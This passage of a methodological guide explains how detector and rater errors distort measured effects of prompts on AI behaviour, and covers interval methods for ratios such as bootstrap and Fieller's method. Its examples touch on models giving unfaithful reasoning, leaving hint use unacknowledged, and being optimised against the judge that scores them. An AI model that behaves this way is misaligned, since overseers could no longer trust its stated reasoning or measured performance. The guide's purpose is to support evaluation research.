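The other condition fails when researchers measure the two effects with different instruments. In coding research, for example, one study may use a test suite that determines exactly whether a behaviour occurred, while another uses a judge. If researchers measure the strong prompt's effect with the detector (17 points) and the mild prompt's with an exact checker (10 points), the ratio is 1.7. Swapping the instruments gives 20 / 8.5, or 2.35. Switching to a better detector mid-project causes the same problem, unless the researchers relabel the earlier responses with the new one.

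*Measurement errors in the binary instrumental variable model* (Jiang and Ding, 2019) proves the general version of this result. The paper covers trials that randomly encourage a treatment, such as one that sent doctors letters urging them to vaccinate patients at risk from flu. Dividing the letter's effect on hospital visits by its effect on vaccinations estimates the vaccine's effect on patients who received it because of the letter. If both sets of records contain errors, but the error rates don't depend on anything else, the estimate is the true ratio multiplied by the J of the hospital records and divided by the J of the vaccination records. Errors in the hospital records therefore pull the estimate towards zero, and errors in the vaccination records push it away from zero.

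A study of AI behaviour has this structure when it divides the effect on one behaviour by the effect on another, for example to find how many false claims a prompt prevents for each extra refusal it causes. Each behaviour needs its own detector. If J is 0.85 for false claims and 0.60 for refusals, the measured ratio is about 1.4 times its true value, even if each detector's error rates are the same in every condition.

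### A common scale factor across many interventions

Schultzberg applies the same reasoning to a company's record of product changes. If a judge has the same J for all of them, it multiplies every effect by the same constant, so the direction of each effect and the ratios between effects stay the same. The judge's scores also remain just as useful for predicting how the changes affect users. In Schultzberg's worked example, the effects on quality predict 60% of the variation in the effects on users, and the figure is still 60% when a judge with a J of 0.85 measures quality.

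The scores predict less well if J varies between product changes for reasons unrelated to the size of the effects. Schultzberg's formula implies that the loss is usually small. For example, if J averages 0.85 with a standard deviation of 0.10, the 60% falls to 59%. In a single ratio, this variation does not average out. If J is 0.95 for one change and 0.75 for another, the measured ratio of their effects is wrong by 27%.

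Error rates that differ between the old and new versions of a product are a more serious problem, because they can reverse the sign of the measured effect. In Schultzberg's example, a judge measures a real 2-point gain as a loss of 0.25 points, so the ratio of this effect to any correctly signed effect would also have the wrong sign. Schultzberg calculates that if sensitivity and specificity each change by at most 3 points between versions, a measured loss of 0.25 points is compatible with any true effect from −3.8 to +3.2 points.

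The same limit applies to a ratio. In the hypothetical study, changes of up to 3 points could shift each detected effect by up to 3 points in either direction. If the detected effects are 17 and 8.5 points, the true ratio could be anywhere from 14 / 11.5 to 20 / 5.5, or about 1.2 to 3.6. The strong prompt would still have the larger effect, but it would no longer be safe to claim that the effect is twice as large.

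### Comparing the ratio under two sets of labels

Human labels allow a direct test of the cancellation. The researchers calculate the ratio of effects twice on the same responses, once from the detector's labels and once from the raters'. Dividing the two results gives

detector's ratio / human ratio = detector-to-human ratio for the first effect / detector-to-human ratio for the second effect

The detector's ratio of effects therefore matches the human raters' ratio only when the detector scales both effects by the same factor. If the ratios differ by more than chance can explain, the detector scales the two effects by different factors, at least relative to the human labels.

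Crayton's matched responses show a clear mismatch between the detector and the raters, although the raters were language models. The Certainty-only prompt kept only the part of the Confidence prompt that expressed confidence in the model's knowledge, so dividing its effect by the Confidence effect indicates how much of the increase in unsupported claims comes from expressing confidence alone. That share is 82% by the detector's labels (9.3 of 11.3 points), 33% by the main rater's (2.3 of 7.0) and 22% by the second rater's (2.3 of 10.7). These percentages are very uncertain, because the Certainty-only effect is a difference of only seven responses in 300 by the main rater's labels. Still, a reader with only the detector's figures would probably have picked the wrong part of the prompt as the main cause.

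The detector-to-rater ratios suggest the same problem. They are 4.0 for Certainty-only against Neutral, 1.6 for Confidence against Neutral, and 0.98 for Confidence against Existence × Directness. If error rates were equal across conditions, the three ratios would differ only by chance. If the raters were also always right, no ratio would exceed 1 except by chance, because equal errors can only shrink an effect. A ratio well above 1 therefore suggests differential error, unless it is due to chance or the raters have a lower J than the detector.

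When the two ratios of effects match, they support the claim that one prompt is stronger than another by that ratio, but not the size of either effect, because detector error may have scaled both effects by the same unknown factor. A very poor detector, with a J of 0.2, would measure effects of 20 and 10 points as 4 and 2, and the ratio would still be exactly 2.0.

Differential error can also inflate both effects while leaving their ratio almost unchanged. This is most likely when the treatments are weaker and stronger versions of the same thing, since their side effects on style may grow along with the behaviour. Suppose the true rates are 10% in the control condition, 12% under the mild prompt and 14% under the strong one, and the detector's false-positive rates are 5%, 10% and 15% respectively. With a sensitivity of 0.90 throughout, the detected effects are 6.1 and 12.0 points. Their ratio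 is 1.97, close to the true 2.0, but each effect is about three times its true size. The detector-to-human ratio for each effect would reveal the error, so researchers should publish it alongside any ratio of effects.

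## Computing and reading a bootstrap interval for a ratio

A ratio of two effects has sampling error from both estimates, so it is usually much less certain than either. If a strong prompt has a measured effect of 20 percentage points and a mild prompt one of 10, each give or take 6 points, the ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.1 to 5. A claim that one prompt is "twice as strong" therefore needs an interval for the ratio itself. Researchers often compute one with the *bootstrap*, which Bradley Efron introduced in 1979. It redraws the existing data at random many times and recomputes the result each time, to estimate how much the result would vary if someone repeated the study.

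### Redrawing whole units

For a ratio of effects, the procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the independent unit, meaning the smallest piece of the study that the researcher sampled separately from the rest. It may be a prompt, a conversation or a training run.
2. Draw as many units as the study contains, at random and with replacement, so that some units appear several times and others not at all. Each unit brings along all its responses, from every condition, with both their detector labels and their human labels.
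3. Recompute both effects from the redrawn units and divide one by the other.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 thousands of times.
5. Sort the ratios and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the limits of a 95% interval.

If each condition has its own units, such as separate training runs, the researcher redraws them within each condition. If the human raters read a stratified sample, the researcher redraws within each stratum and applies the same weights as in the original estimate. With 1,000 repetitions, only 25 ratios lie beyond each limit, so the limits are a little unstable. Using 10,000 repetitions adds almost no work, because nobody has to generate or label anything new.

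The most damaging mistake is to redraw single responses when the unit is a prompt or a run. Suppose the hypothetical study used 20 prompts and collected 50 responses to each in both conditions. In an extreme case, every prompt produces the behaviour either always or never. Two prompts produce it in the control condition, and the same two plus four others produce it in the treated condition. The rates are still 10% and 30%. Redrawing responses gives a standard error of 1.7 points and an interval of about 17 to 23 points for the effect. Redrawing prompts gives a standard error of 8.9 points and an interval of 5 to 40. The wider interval is right if the conclusion is meant to apply to other prompts, because the whole effect comes from four prompts and repeating each one 50 times adds no information.

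Real responses vary more than that, but the error can still be large. If the differences between treated and control responses to the same prompt had a correlation of only 0.1, the correct standard error would be about 2.4 times the one calculated by redrawing responses. Redrawing responses within a fixed set of prompts is valid if the researcher claims only to describe those prompts and says so.

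When the treatment is a training method, the unit is the training run. A study with one run per method can resample its prompts, but the interval describes two particular models and leaves out the variation between runs of the same method. Even with several runs, the bootstrap tends to give intervals that are too narrow. For a simple average over eight runs, a percentile interval is about a fifth narrower than the usual interval based on the t distribution, and with four runs it is about half as wide. In *Ratios*, a guide to confidence limits for ratios, Franz (2007) found that bootstrap intervals fell slightly short of their stated confidence level with fewer than 15 units.

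Keeping each response's detector and human labels together when resampling matters because the two are correlated. In the hypothetical study, the detector-to-human ratio is 0.85 (17 points against 20). If raters label all 1,000 responses in each condition and the responses are independent, the 95% interval for this ratio is about 0.75 to 0.96. Resampling the two sets of labels separately would widen it to about 0.65 to 1.11. Because the wider interval includes 1, the researcher would miss that the detector shrinks the effect, which is clear from the narrower interval.

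Franz also warns against two common shortcuts. The first is to compute a ratio for each unit and average the ratios. Some units will have a denominator close to zero, or exactly zero with yes-or-no labels, and their ratios can dominate the average. In Franz's simulations, this method became less accurate as the sample grew, because the interval narrowed around a biased estimate. The second shortcut is to treat the denominator as exact and account only for uncertainty in the numerator, for example by redrawing the detector's effect but dividing it by a fixed human effect.

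### Log ratios, BCa and Fieller's method

Suppose two separate experiments give an effect of 20 points for the strong prompt and 10 points for the mild one, each with a standard error of 3 points. The estimated ratio is 2.0. Several methods can produce a 95% interval from these figures, and the intervals differ.

The simplest, which statisticians call the delta method or Taylor method, adds and subtracts the same amount on either side of the estimate. This suits ratios badly, because halving the denominator doubles the ratio while doubling the denominator only halves it. Working with the logarithm of the ratio makes those two changes equal in size. The standard error of the log ratio is approximately

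√((3/20)² + (3/10)²) = √(0.15² + 0.30²) = 0.335

and multiplying this by 1.96 gives 0.657. The limits are 2.0 divided by e^0.657 and 2.0 multiplied by it, or 1.04 and 3.86. If the two effects come from the same responses, the formula also needs a term for their covariance. Percentile intervals don't need the logarithm, since taking logs leaves the redrawn ratios in the same order.

The *BCa* bootstrap, short for "bias-corrected and accelerated", uses the same redraws as the percentile method but picks different percentiles. It starts from the share of redrawn ratios that fall below the original estimate. If that share is 55% instead of 50%, the correction for bias alone replaces the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles with the 4.4th and 98.6th. The acceleration term then adjusts for a standard error that grows or shrinks with the estimate. Researchers usually calculate this term by recomputing the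 ratio with one unit left out at a time.

*Fieller's method* avoids division altogether. Edgar Fieller, whose applications included the standardisation of insulin, developed it between the 1930s and the 1950s. Call the two measured effects A and B. If the true ratio is r, then A − rB should differ from zero only by chance. Fieller's method tests every possible value of r and keeps those that satisfy

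(A − rB)² ≤ 1.96² × (variance of A − 2r × covariance + r² × variance of B)

For effects of 20 and 10 points with standard errors of 3, the ratios that pass run from 1.12 to 5.00. The upper limit is far above the estimated ratio of 2.0 because the mild prompt's true effect could be as small as about 4 points. With small samples, a larger value from the t distribution replaces 1.96.

The table shows each method's result for this example and for a second version in which the mild prompt's effect has a standard error of 6 points. The percentile limits assume that the redrawn effects are normally distributed around the estimates.

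| Method | Standard error of mild effect: 3 points | Standard error of mild effect: 6 points |
|---|---|---|
| Mild effect treated as exact | 1.41 to 2.59 | 1.41 to 2.59 |
| Delta method | 0.69 to 3.31 | −0.42 to 4.42 |
| Log ratio | 1.04 to 3.86 | 0.60 to 6.72 |
| Percentile bootstrap | 1.12 to 4.97 | −9.9 to 15.8 |
| Fieller's method | 1.12 to 5.00 | above 0.85 or below −11.3 |

In the first version, the percentile bootstrap and Fieller's method give almost the same interval. The delta method's interval includes 1, although an ordinary test on the same data shows that the strong prompt has the larger effect (a difference of 10 points, p = 0.02).

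Readers who have only two published effects with their intervals, and no way to calculate the covariance, can still use a cruder method, which is to divide one interval by the other. Von Luxburg and Franz (2007), in *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios*, prove that this is safe but cautious. With a 97.5% interval for each effect, the resulting interval covers the true ratio at least 95% of the time. In the first version of the example, that interval runs from 0.79 to 8.2.

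### When the denominator might be zero

With a standard error of 6 points, the interval for the mild prompt's effect runs from about −2 to 22 points, so the data can't rule out an effect of zero. That effect is the ratio's denominator, and as it approaches zero, the ratio grows without limit in the positive or negative direction, depending on its sign. Fieller's method therefore gives every value above 0.85 and every value below −11.3. This result is still somewhat informative because it excludes, for example, a ratio of 0.5, where the strong prompt has only half the effect of the mild one.

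Von Luxburg and Franz explain the odd shape with a drawing. The mild prompt's effect goes on the horizontal axis and the strong prompt's on the vertical one, and an ellipse around the two estimates shows their uncertainty. A ratio is the slope of a line through the origin, and Fieller's limits are the slopes of the two such lines that just touch the ellipse. If the ellipse crosses the vertical axis, the lines from the origin that pass through the ellipse include a vertical one. Lines close to the vertical have huge slopes, positive on one side and negative on the other. If the ellipse contains the origin, every line through the origin passes through the ellipse, so the data exclude no ratio.

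A percentile bootstrap gives a finite interval even here. About 5% of the redraws give the mild prompt a negative effect, and some give it an effect very close to zero, so a few of the ratios are enormous. But every redraw with a nonzero denominator gives a finite ratio, and a sorted list of finite ratios always has a finite 97.5th percentile. The resulting interval, −9.9 to 15.8, is misleading. It includes zero, which would mean that the strong prompt had no effect, although that effect is more than six standard errors from zero. It also excludes a ratio of 50, which requires only that the mild prompt's true effect is 0.4 points. Discarding the redraws with a negative denominator, as a log ratio would require, gives an interval of 0.84 to 16.5, which no longer includes zero, but its upper limit is just as unjustified.

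Such intervals can miss the true ratio almost every time. Suppose the mild prompt's true effect is 0.1 points and the strong prompt's is 20, so the true ratio is 200. An experiment with a standard error of 6 points can't distinguish a mild-prompt effect of 0.1 points from one of 1 point, which would make the ratio 20. If the strong prompt's measured effect is 20 points, the upper percentile limit can't exceed about 53, whatever the mild prompt's measured effect, because too few redraws put the mild prompt's effect close enough to zero. The interval would therefore practically never contain 200. Leon Gleser and Jiunn Hwang proved in 1987 that any method that always gives finite limits for a ratio can fall short of its stated confidence level by an arbitrarily large amount, unless something guarantees that the denominator stays away from zero.

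Franz simulated samples of 20 and 500 pairs from normal distributions and counted how often each method's 95% interval contained the true ratio (its *coverage*). Fieller's method stayed close to 95% throughout. The delta method and the BCa bootstrap also did well where the denominator was usually distinguishable from zero, but failed where it was not. The percentile bootstrap gave results similar to BCa's. Based on these results, Franz recommends the standard bootstrap and the delta method only when the denominator's standard error is less than a third of its mean. The methods can disagree widely when the denominator is barely significant, as it was for one of four ratios in a study by Pang, Gao and Wu. Fieller's upper limit for that ratio was 498, while the other methods Franz tried all put it below 10. Franz did not try the bootstrap on so small a sample.

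Derumigny, Girard and Guyonvarch (2019), in *On the construction of confidence intervals for ratios of expectations*, found that the delta method can fail even in very large samples when the denominator is small. When the denominator had a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 1, coverage came close to 95% only with more than 300,000 observations. The percentile bootstrap reached the right coverage with smaller samples. This is consistent with Franz, since the percentile bootstrap can be better than the delta method and still be wrong when the denominator may be zero. Derumigny and colleagues' proof that the percentile bootstrap works requires the denominator to become large relative to its standard error as the sample grows.

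They also propose a rule of thumb for the delta method. For a 95% interval, the denominator must be at least 6.3 standard errors from zero, about twice Franz's requirement. The table above suggests why the two rules differ. With a standard error of 3 points, the mild effect is 3.3 standard errors from zero, which is enough for the percentile bootstrap to match Fieller's method but not for the delta or log interval to do so. Derumigny and colleagues tried their rule on French survey data, estimating the share of women among people who earned more than a given wage. The denominator stopped meeting the rule at a wage a little above 20,000 euros a month, where only about 40 of the 204,246 respondents remained. At the highest wages, the delta method's lower limit was below zero, which is impossible for a share.

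Fieller's method can also fail. Von Luxburg and Franz tested it at a nominal level of 90% on data with such extreme outliers that the variance was infinite, and its coverage fell below 20%. Coverage also fell below 20% for Hwang's bootstrap, which resamples the test statistic in Fieller's formula instead of the ratio and can therefore return an unbounded result. The coverage of a third method, which divides one bootstrap interval designed for such data by another, never fell below 70%. Rates from yes-or-no labels can't have outliers of this kind, because each label is 0 or 1. For data whose averages are close to normal, including strongly skewed data, von Luxburg and Franz recommend Fieller's method over any bootstrap. Researchers can combine the two approaches by bootstrapping whole units to estimate the variances and the covariance, then entering these into Fieller's formula.

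Whichever method researchers choose, they should not decide whether to report a ratio by looking at its interval. Franz points out that if they publish only the bounded Fieller intervals, the coverage of those intervals can be arbitrarily low. Suppose the mild prompt's true effect is 3 points, with a standard error of 3. The estimate would be significant about 17% of the time, and nearly all the significant estimates would be at least about 6 points, twice the true effect. The published ratios would then typically be less than half their true value.

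### What the interval supports

An interval entirely above 1 shows that the effect in the numerator is larger than the one in the denominator, provided both effects are positive. With Fieller's method, excluding 1 is the same as finding a significant difference between the two effects, because A − rB becomes A − B when r is 1. Excluding 1 doesn't confirm the estimated ratio, so the interval of 1.12 to 5.00 in the first version of the example supports "stronger" but not "twice as strong". To claim that the strong prompt has at least 1.5 times the effect, the researcher would need a lower limit above 1.5.

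An interval that includes 1 doesn't show that the effects are equal, since a very small study would give such an interval even if they differed. Showing that they are close enough to equal requires an equivalence test, with a margin fixed before seeing the results, such as 0.80 to 1.25. The test consists of two one-sided tests, and the ratio passes both at the 5% level if its 90% interval lies entirely inside the margin. Drug regulators use 0.80 to 1.25 when they compare the absorption of a generic drug with that of the original, but there is no particular reason to use it for AI behaviour, where a suitable margin depends on how large an error would change the study's conclusion.

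Showing that two effects are equivalent on a ratio scale requires very precise estimates of both. If two independent effects are truly equal and the margin is 0.80 to 1.25, a study needs each effect to be about 18.5 standard errors from zero to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence. Few studies of AI behaviour come close. The requirement is easier to meet for a detector-to-human ratio, because both effects come from the same responses and much of the sampling error cancels. But the hypothetical detector's ratio of 0.85, measured on 1,000 responses per condition, still has a 90% interval of 0.77 to 0.94. The detector clearly shrinks the effect, since the whole interval is below 1, but the interval extends below 0.80, so we can't conclude that the shrinkage is within the margin.

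A prompt with a significant effect isn't necessarily stronger than one without, though researchers sometimes assume it is and infer a ratio from the two significance tests. In Crayton's results, by the main rater's labels, the Confidence prompt's effect (7.0 points) was significant and the Certainty-only prompt's (2.3 points) was not. The difference between the two effects is 4.7 points. Crayton's two comparisons with Neutral have standard errors of about 2.5 and 2.8 points. If the standard error of this difference is similar, the difference is not significant at the 5% level, and the data don't establish that Confidence is stronger, let alone three times as strong.

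### Detector-to-rater ratios in Crayton's audit

The same audit shows how poorly a ratio can summarise detector error. The detector-to-rater ratio of 4.0 for Certainty-only against Neutral (0.093 / 0.023) is the most striking of the three and the least informative. Its denominator is only 0.8 standard errors from zero, so Fieller's method would give it no upper limit. The detector found 28 more unsupported claims under Certainty-only than under Neutral, and the rater found 7 more. Changing three of the rater's labels could turn that 7 into 10 or 4, which would make the ratio 2.8 or 7.0. Changing seven labels could make the ratio undefined, and changing eight could make it −28.

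The difference between the two effects is far more stable than their ratio. It is 7.0 points, with an interval of 1.3 to 12.8, and changing three of the rater's labels would move it by only one point, to 6.0 or 8.0. The difference also remains meaningful when the human-rated effect is zero, which is when a false effect created by the detector matters most. Researchers who expect some small human-rated effects should therefore use the difference as their main measure of detector error and set any equivalence margin in percentage points. A ratio margin of 0.9 to 1.1 would allow an error of 2 points in an effect of 20 points, but only 0.1 points in an effect of 1 point.

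For Confidence against Neutral (0.113 / 0.070), the rater's effect is 2.8 standard errors from zero. That is enough for a bounded Fieller interval but slightly less than Franz requires for an ordinary bootstrap, so the ratio of 1.6 has a poorly determined upper limit. The interval for the difference, 0.3 to 8.5 points, is easier to interpret.

The ratio (0.163 / 0.167, or 0.98) is a reasonable summary only for the third comparison, between Confidence and the prompt that told the model to assume the invented thing existed, because there the rater's effect is almost six standard errors from zero. The rater's effect is 0.3 points larger than the detector's, with an interval of −3.3 to 4.0. Dividing these limits by the rater's effect of 16.7 points and subtracting the results from 1 puts the ratio between roughly 0.76 and 1.20. The data are therefore consistent with near-perfect agreement, but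 also with a detector that misses a fifth of the effect.

### A published use: the privacy loop

A ratio can also compare an observed effect with the one a theory predicts. Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026) did this in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, a study of AI assistants that remember earlier conversations. A language model played 300 users, each with 24 personal attributes such as age, income and citizenship, who talked to an assistant over 80 sessions. The assistant often mentioned or assumed something it had recorded or guessed earlier. Whether the user confirmed it or let it pass, the information went back into the assistant's memory. Kaneko and colleagues wanted to know whether this loop reinforces itself, so that one mention leads to more mentions and disclosures later.

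Kaneko and colleagues continued the conversations for ten sessions after session 40 while another model edited the assistant's replies. They randomly split each user's attributes into three groups. The editor removed every mention of attributes in the first group, removed only explicit statements and requests for confirmation in the second, and left the third alone. The observed reduction is the drop in first-time disclosures relative to the untouched attributes. To calculate the reduction expected without a loop, they replayed single replies with and without the mentions, measured the effect on the user's next message, and multiplied it by the number of mentions removed. A ratio of observed to predicted reduction above 1 means that a mention affects more than the next message.

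| Mentions removed, sessions 41 to 50 | Users unrestricted | Users filtered to avoid stating attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit only | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| All | 2.3 | 2.0 |

In the unrestricted conversations, for example, users disclosed 58 of every 1,000 untouched attributes for the first time, but 37 when the editor removed all mentions. That is a reduction of 21 per 1,000, while the predicted reduction was 9.2. All four ratios have 95% intervals that exclude 1.

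The bootstrap follows the procedure described above, redrawing whole user profiles 1,000 times so that each user's 24 attributes and all their sessions stay together. It recomputes both the observed and the predicted reduction from each redraw, so the interval allows for error in the prediction. The single-message effects used in the predictions all have intervals that exclude zero, so the denominators are probably far enough from zero for the percentile method to work. The same automatic judges identified disclosures for both parts of the ratio, so a constant scaling error would cancel. The study averages results over four assistant models within each redraw, so the intervals cover variation between users but not between models.

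These results support the claim that removing mentions has a larger effect than single-message effects predict. They support the paper's statement that the reduction is "about twice" the prediction less strongly, because the tables mark which intervals exclude 1 but don't give the limits. An interval around a ratio of 2.3 could exclude 1 and still extend down to 1.1.

Kaneko and colleagues also conclude that the excess over the prediction grows during the ten sessions. Between five and ten sessions, the ratios for removing only explicit mentions rose from 1.2 to 1.6 and from 1.1 to 1.4. Neither interval was marked as excluding 1 after five sessions, but both were after ten. The ratios for removing all mentions rose from 1.6 to 2.3 and from 1.5 to 2.0. All four ratios rose, which suggests growth, but the change in significance alone doesn't establish it. A direct test would use the same redraws,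 computing the ratio after five and after ten sessions in each one and taking an interval for the change.

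## When the detector and the human raters share an assumption

Comparing a detector with human raters reveals only errors they don't share. If both mistake a general apology for an admission of failure, their labels match, the signed error is zero and the detector-to-human ratio is 1. Agreement is evidence of accuracy only to the extent that the detector and the raters err independently.

### Agreement can rise while accuracy falls

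Suppose the detector and a human rater each give every response a score, and each score is the sum of three unrelated parts:

detector's score = truth + shared error + detector's own noise

human's score = truth + shared error + human's own noise

Let the truth and the shared error each have a variance of 1, and let each side's own noise have a variance of 0.5. Both scores then have a variance of 2.5. The truth and the shared error, which appear in both scores, make up 2 of that 2.5, so the scores correlate at 2 / 2.5, or 0.80. The detector's correlation with the truth is only 1 / √2.5, or 0.63. Removing the shared error from both scores moves the two correlations in opposite directions:

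| Correlation | With the shared error | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Detector and human | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Detector and truth | 0.63 | 0.82 |

If the raters still make the error but the detector no longer does, the two correlate at just 0.52. A researcher who chose the detector that agreed most with these raters would therefore reject the more accurate one.

When errors are independent and both scores are equally noisy, the detector's correlation with the truth is the square root of its correlation with the human. This rule gives the correct value of 0.82 without the shared error, but with the shared error it gives 0.89 when the true correlation is 0.63.

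Adding raters doesn't correct an assumption they share with the detector. Averaging many raters removes their individual noise, so their agreement with the detector rises from 0.80 towards 0.89, but the correlation between their average and the truth can't exceed 0.71.

Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Nine Raters, One Index*, apply a model of this kind to nine language models' ratings of how far AI could help with 1,100 combinations of a task and an occupation. Averaging the nine sets of ratings raised the reliability of the ranking from 0.75 to 0.96. Henseke and colleagues point out that this figure can't rule out an error shared by all nine models, because such an error looks exactly like a real difference between tasks. For example, the models may all have learned the same public opinion about which jobs AI will change.

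### When the shared error moves with the treatment

If a shared error adds the same amount to the rates in both conditions, it cancels when the researcher subtracts one rate from the other. It does not cancel if the treatment changes the size of the error. Suppose a training method raises the true rate of admitting failure from 10% to 20%, and also makes the model apologise in another 10% of responses without admitting anything. The detector and the raters following their guide both count these apologies as admissions, and make no other mistakes.

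| | Control | Treated | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 10% | 20% | 10 points |
| Shared error | 0 points | +10 points | +10 points |
| Detector's rate | 10% | 30% | 20 points |
| Human-rated rate | 10% | 30% | 20 points |

The measured effect is twice the true one, but the detector and the raters agree on every response in both conditions, so the detector-to-human ratio is exactly 1. A bootstrap interval for the ratio would have no width, because every resample gives 1. A shared error in the opposite direction can hide an effect. If the treatment led the model to admit failure in a way that neither the detector nor the raters recognised, a shared shift of −10 points would cancel the true effect, and both would measure zero.

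A shared shift also makes the detector's separate errors look smaller. If those errors take 3 points off the effect, the ratio is 7 / 10, or 0.70, without the shared shift and 17 / 20, or 0.85, with it.

### One rubric for both

Researchers often base the judge's instructions and the raters' guide on the same paragraph. Agreement between the judge and the raters then shows that both followed the paragraph, which may not describe the behaviour the researchers claim to measure.

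A great deal can depend on that paragraph. Young's word patterns counted any mention of a hint, while Claude Sonnet 4 looked for the hint as a reason for the answer. The patterns backed by the panel of judges gave an overall rate 13 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4's (82.6% against 69.7%), but the gap is much larger for some types of hint:

| Type of hint | Patterns plus panel of judges | Claude Sonnet 4 |
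|---|---|---|
| Another person's opinion (sycophancy) | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model's own supposed earlier answer (consistency) | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Metadata attached to the question | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Grader hacking | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Unethical information | 88.4% | 79.4% |

If we treat the types of hint as conditions, the sign of the effect depends on which labels we use. Models acknowledged another person's opinion 17 points more often than a grader hint according to the patterns-plus-panel labels, but 24 points less often according to Claude Sonnet 4's. Random error can't explain this, because the disagreements were almost all in one direction. Of the 2,034 sycophancy cases, the patterns and panel alone counted 883 as acknowledgements, and Claude Sonnet 4 alone counted 2.

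Raters would probably confirm the first result if they looked for any mention of the hint, and the second if they looked for a reason, so either study could report excellent agreement with humans.

This choice also affects *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the companion study that supplied the cases. It reports that models acknowledge consistency and sycophancy hints least often, and its rates match those from Claude Sonnet 4, which Young calls an independent validation judge. By the patterns-plus-panel labels, models acknowledge sycophancy hints most often. Claude Sonnet 4 is not on the panel, but it reads the same text, so it could share any mistake that comes from reading the text alone.

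### Raters who start from the detector's output

A rater who sees the detector's label may adopt its mistakes. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) reviews how language-model judges can mislead research on search engines. It cites experiments in which people conformed to a model's answer even when it was demonstrably wrong, and adds that tired raters often approve labels without examining them.

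The detector can also influence the raters if it is used to select what they read, as it was in Dhuri's first round. The influence is subtler when researchers keep only the prompts on which the detector found the behaviour. The test set then over-represents wording the detector detects, so raters will find few cases it missed, even if they read every response.

The reference may be a copy of the labels it is supposed to test. *Same Output, Different Gold* (Kulshreshtha, Dalmia and Mukherji, 2026) found this in a benchmark for locating personal information in customer-service messages in six languages. Two annotators had labelled nearly every message. When they disagreed and nobody adjudicated, an undocumented rule almost always kept the first annotator's version. As a result, the published reference was identical to one of the two annotators' labels on 94.9% of the 2,628 messages that experts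 later relabelled from scratch.

Kulshreshtha and colleagues scored each annotator's labels as if they were a system's output, computing F1 first against the published reference and then against the experts' labels.

| | Published reference | Experts' reference |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator | 91.6 | 86.7 |
| Second annotator | 88.8 | 86.8 |
| Difference | +2.8 (1.6 to 4.0) | −0.1 (−1.2 to 0.9) |

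The first annotator's lead disappeared, a change of 2.95 points (interval 1.97 to 3.87). Copying probably explains much of the lead. On the 135 messages where the published reference matched neither annotator, changing the reference moved the lead by 0.1 points, but the interval (−2.8 to 2.9) is too wide to settle the question. Both "systems" were people, so the size of the distortion may differ for AI models.

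Researchers studying AI behaviour can make the same mistake by asking raters to correct the detector's labels instead of labelling from scratch. The corrected labels keep every error the raters miss. If the researchers then use those labels to compare two detectors, the results will tend to favour the one whose labels the raters corrected. A simple test is to count how often the reference labels exactly match each set of labels being compared. In the benchmark, the published reference matched the first annotator's labels on 83.4% of messages and the second's on 76.1%, while the experts' labels matched each annotator's on 70.5%.

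Problems also arise when a judge helps shape the outputs it later scores. Dietz and colleagues tested this with Umbrela, a language-model tool that grades how relevant a document is to a search. When comparing pairs drawn from 60 search systems, Umbrela and human judges disagreed about which system was better in only 8% of pairs. The researchers then used Umbrela's grades to reorder every system's results and scored the new rankings with Umbrela again. Disagreement with the human judges rose to 18%. Twelve systems now scored above 0.95 out of 1 by Umbrela's grades, but only 0.68 to 0.72 by human labels.

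Human labels showed that the reordering did improve the rankings, so it was reasonable to use the judge inside the system. The mistake was using the same judge to measure the improvement. A study of AI behaviour has the same problem when it trains a model to score well with a judge and then uses that judge to measure the result. In the search experiment, human labels revealed the inflation because the human judges had played no part in the reordering. Labels from a closely related language model might not have revealed it.

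### Labels inherited from the condition

Sometimes researchers assign the reference labels without reading the responses. A researcher may prompt a model to deceive, label all its responses "deceptive", label its responses to an ordinary prompt "honest", and test a detector on the two groups. The detector can score well by recognising differences in length or tone that the prompts caused, and may not be detecting deception.

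Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, propose a measure of how much room a set of labels leaves for such shortcuts. They call it *validation power*:

validation power = human agreement with the labels − agreement of the best surface-only predictor

The surface-only predictors use features such as length, punctuation, character patterns and counts of hedging words, or predict which condition produced a text. If such a predictor matches the labels as well as people do, validation power is zero, and a judge's agreement with those labels is no evidence that the judge detects the behaviour.

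On a set whose labels were taken directly from the condition, a predictor that used only surface features picked the preferred text in 99.6% of 5,078 pairs. Chen and colleagues also tested four public collections of paired chatbot answers that researchers use to validate judges, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. The predictor was right on 54.7% of pairs in RM-Bench, 62.4% in RewardBench and RewardBench 2, and 67.4% in the human votes of MT-Bench. RewardBench's designers tried to keep the preferred answer from being the longer one, but always picking the shorter answer is right on 59.7% of RewardBench pairs.

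These results provide only one of the two figures needed for the subtraction, because they don't include human agreement on the same pairs. If people matched MT-Bench's votes 80% of the time, for example, the benchmark's validation power would be about 13 points. The predictor must also receive the material in the same format as the judge. On RM-Bench, the predictor's chance-corrected agreement was 0.22 on single answers but 0.10 on pairs.

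If the surface-only predictor scores high, agreement alone can't show that a judge did anything better than use the shortcut, though the score doesn't prove that a particular judge uses it. Researchers studying an effect can also calculate it from the predictor's labels. If these labels reproduce most of the human-rated effect, the treatment may have changed little except style.

### Cues that sway raters and judges alike

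Human raters may share a detector's bias toward surface features. MT-Bench's labels are human votes, and surface features predicted them better than they predicted the labels in the other three public collections. Chen and colleagues can't tell whether people liked answers for their surface features or whether better answers also tend to look different. A judge with the same preferences would agree with the voters in either case. The same problem weakens the check in the study of Gap employees, where human graders tested whether a language model had unfairly rewarded longer plans. If the graders also rewarded length for its own sake, their scores could not reveal that bias.

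The detector and the human raters can also both rely on whether an answer is correct. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, studied 1,303 pieces of model reasoning that human annotators had labelled as faithful, meaning that the stated reasoning produced the answer, or unfaithful. The annotators probably knew whether each answer was right. They labelled 45% of the reasoning behind wrong answers unfaithful, but only 14% of the reasoning behind right ones.

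The researchers then asked a judge, GPT-4o mini, to score the same reasoning. They measured its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random unfaithful example above a random faithful one. Guessing gives 0.5, the judge reached 0.78, and labelling every wrong answer "unfaithful" reached 0.70. The judge never saw the correct answers, but its scores also predicted which answers were wrong (0.68), so it may agree with the annotators partly because both react to wrong answers.

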